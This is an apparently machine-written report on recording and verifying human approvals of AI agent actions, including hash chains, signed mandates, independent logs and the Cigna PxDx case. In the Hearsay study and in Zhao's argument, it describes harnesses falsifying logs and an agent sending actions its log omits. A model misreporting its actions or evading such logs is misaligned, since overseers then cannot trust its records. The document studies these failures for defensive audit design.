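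The record should keep a copy of the approver's authority as it stood at the time. If it only links to the staff directory, a manager promoted in January will seem to have had the higher approval limit the previous November. Many organizations lack even a more basic record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28 per cent of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

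The software can keep either a copy of the screen or a fingerprint of it, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recreate the screen from it, so for consequential actions the organization needs the copy too. It should also log which documents the approver opened and let the approver note checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call.

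The log should also include requests that expire or that someone cancels. Without them, a manager who let twenty doubtful payments lapse would seem never to have objected to anything.

Of the conditions, the time of display is the easiest to miss. Fruxon's run history shows how long the agent waited for an answer, but a reviewer may spend only forty seconds on a request that waited three hours. The software can work out the other conditions later if it has logged every request and answer. Storing the counts in each record is still safer, because the organization may have deleted the neighbouring entries by the time someone asks. "Session" also needs a fixed definition, such as all the work since the last break of at least fifteen minutes.

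### A completed record for the €48,000 payment

In this invented record, the manager approved the payment, and the approval screen was a good one.

```
Record             PAY-0193, Tuesday 24 November 2026

IDENTITY AND AUTHORITY
Decider            Person
Approver           J. Berg, account fin-017, two-factor login 13:05
Authority          Finance manager, payments up to €50,000,
                   1 January to 31 December 2026, not delegated
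Task given by      Accounts clerk, account fin-031

ACTION
Tool               bank_transfer
Arguments          Supplier 2217; €48,000.00; invoice 88-1043;
                   account XX00 1234 5678 9012 3456
Software           Invoice agent 3.2, model M-7.1, harness 5.1
Policy             Payments policy 14, rule 6: account changed
                   in the last 30 days

INFORMATION
Screen             Copy SCR-90412, fingerprint 7c1e...a94b
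Warnings shown     "Account replaced the usual one on Monday"
                   "No record of a call to the supplier"
Evidence opened    Invoice (11 s), purchase order (8 s)
Not opened         History of the supplier's file
Checks elsewhere   None entered

DECISION
Outcome            Approved without changes
Reason             "Matches PO"

CONDITIONS
Requested          10:58:20
Displayed          14:01:38
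Decided            14:02:17 (39 s after display)
Requests waiting   23
Session so far     31 approvals since 13:05
Deadline           Bank cut-off 16:00
Earlier refusals   1, deputy approver, 10:47:
                   "New account, call supplier first"

RESULT             See separate entry OUT-0193
```

An ordinary log might have recorded only the account, the tool, the decision ("accept") and the time (14:02). This record shows that Berg had the authority to approve the payment and that the screen showed the right warnings. It also shows that a colleague had refused the same payment that morning, and that Berg's reason doesn't address the colleague's objection.

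It doesn't prove that Berg ignored the warnings, which take only a few seconds to read. Berg may have phoned the supplier and forgotten to note it. The conditions count partly in Berg's favour, since the company let one person give 31 approvals in an hour with 23 more requests waiting.

Text like this takes up little space. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) estimates that an agent writing 10,000 log records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Screen copies are larger, but a company with ten individual sign-offs a day can easily store them.

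### What current formats leave out

*Agent Audit Trail* is one person's draft proposal, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. It covers the agent's side thoroughly, with fields for the agent's identity and version, the policy, and whether the software wrote the record before or after the action.

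The draft provides little for recording human involvement. An optional "human_override" field, used when a person intervenes in or overrides the agent's action, holds a pseudonym or role, a reason and the original action. It is unclear whether a plain "yes" counts as intervening. In the draft's example, a £500 transfer, the record contains a decision of type "approve" with a confidence of 0.97. The agent made that decision and the record includes no person, but an auditor skimming the log could easily mistake it for a human sign-off.

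The draft also protects privacy by requiring fingerprints in place of the tool's arguments, so an investigator would need a separate copy of the arguments to find out which account the agent paid. The draft allows such a copy only in a separate system with access controls, linked to the log by the record's number. Organizations can add their own fields to the record for details such as the length of the queue.

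Surapani and colleagues propose logging the original instruction, the chain of delegation, the tool's inputs and outputs, the policy decision with its approval status, and links to whatever influenced the action. With this record, a reader could answer most questions about authority. They also warn of rubber-stamping, but none of these fields would help a reader detect it.

Two broader designs for agent systems focus more on the approver. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats a human decision as evidence in itself, and *ANASSA* (2026) records which version of the agent's plan the person authorized.

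| Format | Who, and with what authority | What the approver saw | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Pseudonym or role, if a person intervenes | Optional fingerprint of the context sent to a person | Reason and original action, if a person intervenes | Time of each event |
| Surapani and colleagues | Delegation chain, scope and validity | Not listed | Approval status and matching rule | Not listed |
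| *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* | Identity and authority | Information presented | Decision and changes | Time of decision |
| *ANASSA* | Identity or role | Evidence viewed | Decision and any change | Time of decision |
| Fruxon | Verified person and channel | Exact arguments; no screen copy listed | Approved, rejected, cancelled or expired, with comment | Time of each event; how long the run waited |
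| Agno (one example) | Not shown | Not shown | Status | Not shown |

Agno's full database may hold more than its short example shows. The other five have no field for the length of the queue, the approvals already given that session or earlier refusals of the same request. Their designers were probably thinking of intruders and disobedient agents rather than tired but authorized managers. A company that buys one of these products will most likely have to add fields for these conditions itself.

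### Whether to make approvers give a reason

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires a named approval and a recorded justification for the most serious actions. Hospitals have tried something similar for years. Doctors who override a software warning that a prescription may be unsafe often have to enter a reason.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. In 38 per cent of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert. Fewer than one override in 200 had a typed comment, and 68 per cent of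 those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

But when pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records, they judged 79 per cent appropriate. An empty reason is therefore poor evidence that a decision was bad.

A sensible-looking reason can mislead too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often at clinics linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 otherwise justified overrides, the prescriber selected "will monitor as recommended", but the patients' charts showed that the monitoring took place in only 43 of those cases. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of another hospital, a promise to monitor was the most common reason given, at 33 per cent.

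Reasons about the past were more reliable. When prescribers said that the patient had already tolerated the two drugs together, the charts supported them in 63 of 78 cases. Slight and colleagues also found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of 80 overrides marked "other" with no explanation, so the surrounding documents were often more useful to an investigator than the reason field.

Doctors also close warnings in ways that don't require a reason. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning that doctors could close only by accepting it, giving a reason or choosing "remind me next visit". They chose the reminder, which needed no justification, for 182 of 1,243 warnings. Some were probably busy, but Samal and colleagues note that choosing the reminder may have been a workaround.

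The typed comments in that study ranged from "x" to "angioedema to ACE!", which meant that the recommended type of drug had caused dangerous swelling. One doctor complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". The warning appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's file, so this doctor had identified a real design fault.

Finding such faults may be the best use of free-text reasons. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, describe an alert that kept recommending insulin to patients who were already on it. Researchers used doctors' comments to help trace the problem to an error in the alert's logic. One hospital collected 85,886 comments in a year, far more than its staff could read. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the comments on eight alerts, and experts rated its summaries as more complete than those by two physicians.

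The doctors in these studies saw far more warnings than a finance manager should see payments to approve. In the Saudi hospitals, the software produced about three warnings for every inpatient drug order. People who have to give a reason only ten times a day may write better ones. Even so, an entry in a compulsory "Reason" box is weak evidence that anyone examined the action, and people mostly learn to type "ok" when routine approvals require a reason.

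A specific question about something the approver has already done is more useful. For a changed bank account, the screen could ask whom the manager called, on which number and when. The company can check that answer against its phone records. The screen should also offer the answer "I haven't confirmed it", which keeps the payment on hold. Without that option, a manager who hasn't called may type "x" or invent a call.

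### Records that monitor the approvers

A log that shows whether a manager was overworked also reveals how fast they work. In Germany, employers need the agreement of the works council, the employees' elected representatives, before they introduce technology for monitoring staff behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it almost certainly covers a log with names and viewing times. If the company and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the company should start talks before it builds the log.

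The GDPR, which also applies, requires a specific purpose for personal data and forbids collecting more than that purpose needs or keeping the data longer than necessary. The company could commit in writing to use the conditions for investigating incidents, checking the oversight process and setting workloads, but not for setting pay or ranking employees. An auditor could open individual records, while the manager's boss could see only team totals.

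Recording keystrokes, mouse movements or video of the approver would add little to the fields in the table and would be much harder to justify. Close monitoring can also make the measurements less reliable, because approvers who learn that short viewing times look bad can leave the screen open while they do something else.

Sharif recommends identifying the human operator by a pseudonym or a role. A role alone isn't enough, because three people may serve as finance manager in one year. A pseudonym works if a separate, restricted list connects it to a name and the company keeps that list for as long as it keeps the records. Approvers should be able to see their own records, which may be their best defence if a payment goes wrong.

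The log also holds data about people who never used the agent. A copy of the screen for a rejected job application might contain the candidate's employment history. Surapani and colleagues warn that complete logs become valuable targets for attackers, and recommend encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly argues that a record should be minimal enough to protect privacy. For a sign-off, that means keeping the screen copy in a separate, more restricted store and putting only its fingerprint and location in the main log.

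### Deleting personal data without losing the sign-off

A rejected candidate may ask the employer to erase their data. The GDPR gives people that right, but the exceptions include data the employer needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The employer can therefore often keep the proof of a sign-off for a while, but probably not every document that was on the screen. The law may also require it to keep some logs for a set period.

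Deleting an entry is awkward because many audit logs are hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Removing an entry breaks the chain, just as tampering would. Three designs deal with this differently.

Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time and original fingerprint, so checking software can accept the break. But the rest of the record is deleted, including who intervened and why. An employee could also use a false erasure request to remove an embarrassing approval, so each deletion needs its own sign-off.

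*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorization service that keeps the log entry and clears only the encrypted content attached to it. The chain remains intact because its fingerprints cover the decision and a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content itself. The log also records the clearing. This suits sign-offs well because the employer can still prove that a recruiter approved or refused something at 14:02 after the candidate's history is gone.

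Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying an encryption key. With that method, the software encrypts each case with its own key and deletes the key when the data must be erased. This makes every copy unreadable, including copies in old backups, which would remain if the company only cleared the live database. The method doesn't work with a single master key like the one in Kodathala's service, because destroying that key would erase everyone's data at once. The company must also make sure no backup of the deleted key survives and nobody accidentally loses the other keys.

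A fingerprint kept after the content is deleted can still reveal personal data. If a company has twelve approvers, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all twelve names and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before computing the fingerprint, keeping that value secret, and deleting it along with the content.

Whatever method it uses, the company needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as an incident or complaint arises. It also shouldn't delete the conditions much earlier than the approver's name, or the record will still show who approved the payment but not the backlog.

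### When the record can't be written

Sooner or later the log's database will crash or run out of space while someone is approving a payment. The software can then hold the payment (fail closed) or let it go ahead without a proper record (fail open).

If Fruxon can't save a human decision, such as an approval, the request stays pending and the agent doesn't continue. It saves entries for new requests and expiries less reliably, so some may be missing, and a count of waiting requests based on them could be too low.

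Shaw tested a service that saves each decision to a log before returning it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage, every decision the service returned was in the log. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Over five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions the service had already returned. The log still passed its integrity check, because nothing in a shortened log shows that the newest entries are missing.

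These tests ran on one laptop and didn't include a power failure. Saving the record first took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision, and one customer's log could handle a median of about 58 decisions a second. That could slow a busy system that checks every tool call, but a company with 400 requests a day wouldn't notice the delay.

The product that Shaw tested nevertheless fails open by default, letting the action run and leaving a "gap marker", an entry showing that the action ran without a decision. Failing open makes sense when waiting does more harm than acting, such as when an agent shuts down an overheating machine. Any action important enough to need a person's sign-off should normally fail closed, and an administrator should check the setting before the first outage.

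Slow systems can also create duplicate records. In Shaw's tests, 65 calls were recorded twice because the client gave up waiting and wrote a gap marker while the service was still saving its decision. Each request therefore needs a unique number that stays the same across retries, so that an auditor doesn't count two approvals and the bank doesn't receive two transfers. If the log is still down at the 16:00 cut-off, the €48,000 goes out the next day.

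## Tying the approval to the action and protecting the record

Even a good record can show that a manager approved a payment and that a payment went out without proving that the two payments were the same or that nobody has changed the record since. Banks and security engineers dealt with much of this problem long before AI agents existed. Agents make it harder because the same harness usually requests the approval, runs the action and writes the log.

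### Binding the approval to the arguments

Suppose the harness stores only "PAY-0193: approved". Anyone who can edit PAY-0193 before the transfer runs can then decide what the manager approved. To prevent this, the approval has to cover the exact arguments:

1. The harness fixes the arguments and writes them out in a standard form.
2. It computes a fingerprint of that text.
3. The approver logs in and authorizes the fingerprint. A system outside the agent signs the result with a key that the agent can't use.
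4. Just before the money moves, the payment tool computes the fingerprint again from the arguments it is about to use. If the two fingerprints differ, it stops.
5. The approval expires after a set time, or as soon as the tool has used it.

For the third step, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging agents' actions, recommends a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action.

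It is easy to forget to put data in a standard form before fingerprinting it. "48000" and "48,000.00" are the same amount but have different fingerprints, and reordering the fields in a file changes its fingerprint too. Without a standard form, the fingerprint check would block valid payments, and someone would soon switch it off. UCP, a protocol for online shopping by agents, prescribes a single way of writing the data that people sign.

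Suppose that on Monday morning, before the fraudster's email arrived, the manager had approved the €48,000 invoice for payment on Tuesday. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Approved on Monday at 10:00 | About to run on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €48,000.00 | €48,000.00 |
| Invoice | 88-1043 | 88-1043 |
| Account | Ends in 7781 | Ends in 3456 |
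| Fingerprint | 4d1e | b8a0 |

The new bank account changes the fingerprint, so Monday's approval is void and the payment needs a new one.

This works only if the arguments include the account number. Some payment tools take a supplier number and look up the account when they run. The arguments would then be "supplier 2217, €48,000" on both days, the fingerprints would match, and the money would go to the fraudster. Files have the same problem. The contents of report.csv can change after someone approves sending it, so the fingerprint has to cover the contents.

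Binding would not have helped in the original story, because the manager approved the payment after the bank details had changed. It would have tied the approval to the fraudster's account. Only the warnings on the screen or a phone call could have prevented the loss.

People can't read fingerprints, so they have to trust that the text on the screen describes the action they are authorizing. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers authorized a different transaction from the one they saw. The system should therefore generate the text from the same data as the fingerprint, preferably on a device that the agent and its harness don't control, such as the manager's phone.

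An approval also gets less reliable with age because the facts behind it can change, so a sign-off from Tuesday shouldn't release money three weeks later. Limiting each approval to one use stops the agent from paying the same invoice twice, and including the request number in the fingerprint distinguishes two genuine €90 payments to the same account.

### The EU's rule for payments

European banks already have to do something similar when customers pay online. The requirement is called dynamic linking and is in Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which UK law reproduces under the heading *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code that confirms the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information it displays to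 the payer against tampering.

The rule may not protect against a change of bank account. The European Banking Authority's official answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, notes that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. A bank can use the account number, but it may include only part of it in the code, or none, as long as it meets the other requirements. If a bank identified the payee by name alone, switching the payment to a new account under the same supplier's name might not invalidate the code.

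For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but someone could move €20,000 from one supplier in the batch to another without changing either. A company that lets a manager approve forty transfers together should fingerprint the full list, including the amount and account number for each transfer.

Dynamic linking also covers only the last step, between the payer and the bank. If the manufacturer's agent prepares a payment file and an employee confirms it in the banking app, the code shows what the employee confirmed there. It doesn't connect that confirmation to an earlier approval on the agent's screen, so the company has to compare the two itself.

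### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to agents that shop on people's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents. The merchant can see from the checkout mandate what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the payment can see from the payment mandate that the agent may pay for it.

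When the user is present, the merchant first signs the final shopping basket. The user then approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the signed basket, which would no longer match if the price or the goods changed. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, an investigator can check that the mandates, the basket and the receipts belong together.

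The user can also sign in advance and leave. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an "open" mandate with these conditions, and the agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" one for a particular purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions. As with other standing permissions, a record should not list the open mandate as a sign-off on the particular purchase.

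AP2 has some weaknesses as evidence of human approval. One company may play every role, including agent, trusted surface and payment processor, in which case its signatures only confirm its own account of events. A merchant may also accept a signature because the agent's provider is on a list of trusted companies, without checking a credential that belongs to the user. The documentation still lists bank transfers as future work, so the protocol wouldn't yet cover the €48,000 payment.

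### Why a click in the agent's window is not authorization

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on rules for any kind of agent action. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can use existing login and permission standards. According to its status page, the IETF's working group on the identity of software in mixed environments has since adopted the text and is developing it under a new name. It is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

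It states that confirmations an agent's software collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and that the software must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could send an approval request to the manager's phone and, once the manager approves, issue a grant that the payment service can verify. The agent never handles the manager's password.

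The reasoning is sound, because a payment service can't check a click in someone else's program, and a bug or an attacker could produce the same message. The drawbacks are that someone has to run a second system and approvers have to answer on another device. That would be excessive for renaming a file, but it seems reasonable for an irreversible payment.

Kasselman and colleagues also identify a gap in the existing protocol for phone approvals, which assumes that the program requesting access starts the process. But an agent may not need approval until halfway through a task, when the payment service checks the amount and requires someone to confirm it. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that this gap has already led to another draft.

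That draft is Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*. Applied to the manufacturer, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks the payment service to transfer €48,000.
2. The service holds the request and returns a signed description of the payment, called a challenge.
3. The agent passes the challenge on unchanged, and a client program takes it to the authorization server.
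4. The server checks the signature, works out who has to approve, and shows that person the details from the challenge.
5. If the person agrees, the server issues a token for this payment only. The agent tries again with the token, and the service checks the token against the payment before sending the money.

The server must not base its decision on the agent's own description of the payment. The draft recommends single-use tokens for high-impact actions.

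Some details need attention before anyone copies the draft's examples. The sample payment identifies the recipient as "Example Ltd" without an account number, which could allow the kind of fraud in the invoice case. The sample challenge expires after five minutes, but the manager in the completed record opened the request three hours after it arrived, so a company would need a longer limit for waiting requests and a short one for the token. The approving party can also be an automated policy, so a token proves that the server authorized the payment but not that a person did.

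Kasselman and colleagues require logs to reveal tampering and to include a minimum list of fields, among them the action and the decision. Zhao points out that the adopted version of this list omits the arguments that determine what an action does, such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing which account the company paid.

### A hash chain with three entries

Once the approval and the action match, the company has to protect the record of both. A hash chain helps by giving each entry a fingerprint computed from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

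| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Text | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 10:47, deputy approver refuses the payment | a1f3 |
| 2 | a1f3 | 14:02, J. Berg approves the payment | 5c02 |
| 3 | 5c02 | 14:03, bank accepts the transfer | e97b |

After the money has gone, someone at the company may want to hide the 10:47 refusal. If they change "refuses" to "approves", the fingerprint of entry 1 becomes, say, 77d0. Entry 2 still contains the old fingerprint, a1f3, so the check fails. Deleting entry 1 leaves entry 2 pointing at an entry that no longer exists, and swapping two entries also breaks the links.

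But a person with full control of the log can then recalculate entries 2 and 3. The chain passes the check again with a different last fingerprint, so only someone who kept a copy of the original, e97b, can tell. The same applies if entry 3 disappears, as the newest decisions did in Shaw's tests.

The company therefore has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine each batch of entries into one fingerprint and publish it on a public blockchain. In their tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries cost $2.30.

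Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. Two firms that trust the same auditor or timestamp service can rely on it instead. A public blockchain is useful when parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party. The manufacturer could send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every hour. An attacker who took over the log at 14:30 could then rewrite entries made since 14:00, but nothing earlier.

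No arrangement of this kind can ensure that entries are true or that none are missing. If the harness had not recorded the refusal, the chain would start with Berg's approval and pass every check. If the harness had written "J. Berg approves" without a click from Berg, the chain would preserve that false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system and that it can't guarantee that new entries are trustworthy after an attacker takes over the machine.

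### Checking the claim "a person approves every external email"

A log can be unaltered without being complete, and this difference determines what a company can prove. Zhao illustrates this with the hypothetical firm whose agent emailed a document to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window. The firm tells others that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check.

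An auditor could check a narrower statement than the original, that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to have approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint before the email went out. This statement leaves out emails without attachments, and one grant may cover several documents.

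The auditor then needs records from three different writers: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which all external email passes. Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim:

- **Contradicted:** the records prove that at least one email broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants has to be complete for the period.
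- **Supported:** the records show that the auditor has found every email, and each one complies.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor has to name the record that is missing.

| Email | What the records contain | Finding for this email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the grant three seconds before the agent sent the email | Complies |
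| tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete log of grants has no match | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway shows a delivery from the agent's account that the agent's log doesn't contain | Undecidable |

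The second email alone contradicts the claim for all of March. The auditor should not report a violation for tx-31, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. Losing the log is itself a failure, and the auditor should report it separately. In the last case, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain is valid, but it has one fewer email than the gateway's log. Other people can use the same account, so the gateway's log doesn't prove that the agent sent the extra email.

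An auditor can contradict a claim with one bad email but needs evidence about every email to support it. Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that the agent's own log can never provide this evidence. In the first, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log or adding a hash chain does not change this, because email C was never in it.

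The same argument works for approvals. When only the harness records that a person approved each payment, its log could look the same even if one payment had no approval. A company with no other record can't support the claim that a person approved every payment, however carefully its managers worked.

The proof depends on some generous assumptions, such as that the independent logs are accurate and that an approval under someone's account came from that person. Support also requires more than a second log, because the gateway's log would be incomplete too if the agent could send email without using the gateway. Zhao invented the records and hasn't tested how well auditors would apply the method.

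The manufacturer's bank statement is already a good independent record of its payments. Each day, someone outside the team that runs the agent can compare the statement with the log of grants. A payment without a matching grant needs an explanation, and so does a grant whose payment never arrived. The comparison should cover the account numbers as well as the amounts.

### A log outside the harness

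Zhao's point about logs has some experimental support. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs. A second log, which the harness couldn't change, exposed all 28 false records.

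The hash chain's result of zero was predictable because the harness computed the chain after falsifying the text. It would be more useful to know how well the second log works when the falsehoods are less obvious. The second log records everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. Software then checks each log against the other. Anything missing from the harness's log is an omission, and anything found only there is an invention or an alteration.

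In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions flagged 15, all of which were in fact missing something. In an earlier test on five log formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended the list of exceptions. A company that builds such a comparison will probably need to spend time adjusting it.

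Those 15 incomplete records came from SWE-agent, another programming agent, which nobody had tampered with. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps that look just like concealment can therefore occur without any tampering.

Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. In one study, groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37 per cent of altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the clean ones. The language model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones caught about half of the alterations.

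The agents companies can buy rarely come with a second log. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log written by the same software. A second model from another company also found none.

The study covered only short programming tasks, and the end-user products among the agents ran with every confirmation answered in advance, so no person approved anything. A click on "approve" normally bypasses both points that the second log monitors. Such a log could show that the agent sent €48,000 to an account the harness never recorded, but not whether Berg approved the payment. Only an independent record written by the system where Berg logs in could show that.

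Whoever runs the second log can also falsify it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by comparing the log with the model company's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched exactly. If no outside company keeps such copies, the second log protects against a faulty or rigged harness but not against whoever runs the log.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that receives an agent's request is often the best source of evidence about the action, because it has the request itself and its operator usually has no reason to hide the agent's mistakes. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that this service sign a receipt for every call. In the payment case, the bank's receipt would record that the agent requested a certain transfer at 14:03 and whether the bank carried it out.

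Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service sign the receipt with its own key and encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it. The service then publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log that reveals later changes. Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the service's key, so they can't forge a receipt. Each receipt takes up about half a kilobyte and, in Figuera's tests, required about half a millisecond of computing time.

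A receipt contains fingerprints of the request and the response, which could link it to the sign-off. If the approval system and the bank wrote the payment in the same standard form, the fingerprint that Berg authorized would match the one on the bank's receipt. An auditor could then confirm, without relying on the harness, that the executed payment was identical to the approved one. If they used different forms, the auditor would have to compare the account number and the amount by hand.

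Receipts also have gaps. An action that involves no outside service, such as deleting a local file, produces no receipt, and neither does an action on a service that doesn't take part. A dishonest service can sign a false receipt. The public log might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several logs or downloading a log in full, which is more reliable but takes a lot of resources.

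The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to offer receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A company can get part of the benefit without the protocol. Banks already provide statements and payment confirmations, and email providers and software hosts often keep logs that customers can export. The manufacturer should have these sent straight to the finance or audit team, because if the agent downloads and files the bank statement, the company is again relying on the agent to report its own actions accurately.

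## Testing whether approvals are real

A bank's receipt can prove that the payment a manager approved is the one that went out, but not that the manager examined it. An organization can test whether people examine what they approve by looking for patterns in its approval records, or by putting deliberately wrong proposals in the queue and counting how many are approved. Approval records from the American health insurer Cigna appeared in the press and then in a lawsuit.

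### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, an insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing such rejections in bulk. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses that justify the treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor, who signs the denial.

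According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. PxDx is not an AI agent, but the doctors were in much the same position as a manager who approves an agent's proposals.

The case against the reviews holds even without the 1.2-second figure, because one doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim, too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna's managers could have made this calculation, because the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

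The Cigna Group's public reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, describes PxDx as simple code matching without AI. Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

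Cigna may be right that most of the denials followed its coverage rules. If two codes are enough to decide a claim, a doctor has little to add. But then the software is making the decision, and the patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 allege that their policies promised a decision by a medical director.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, but the judge held that the policy's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, including the 1.2-second figure, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

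Cigna's records also helped the company in court. Cigna sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and it had no such letter on file for three of the six original plaintiffs, so those three lost their claims about the system.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month both sides proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent other patients as a class, and the two sides would argue the request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

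### How each measure misleads

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, and how often approvers escalate or override. Software can easily collect all of these, but each can make an approver look better or worse than they are.

The approval rate is the least informative measure, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect approver would refuse only two more requests in a month of 200 than someone who approves everything without reading it. An approver who refused two requests at random would have the same approval rate as the perfect one.

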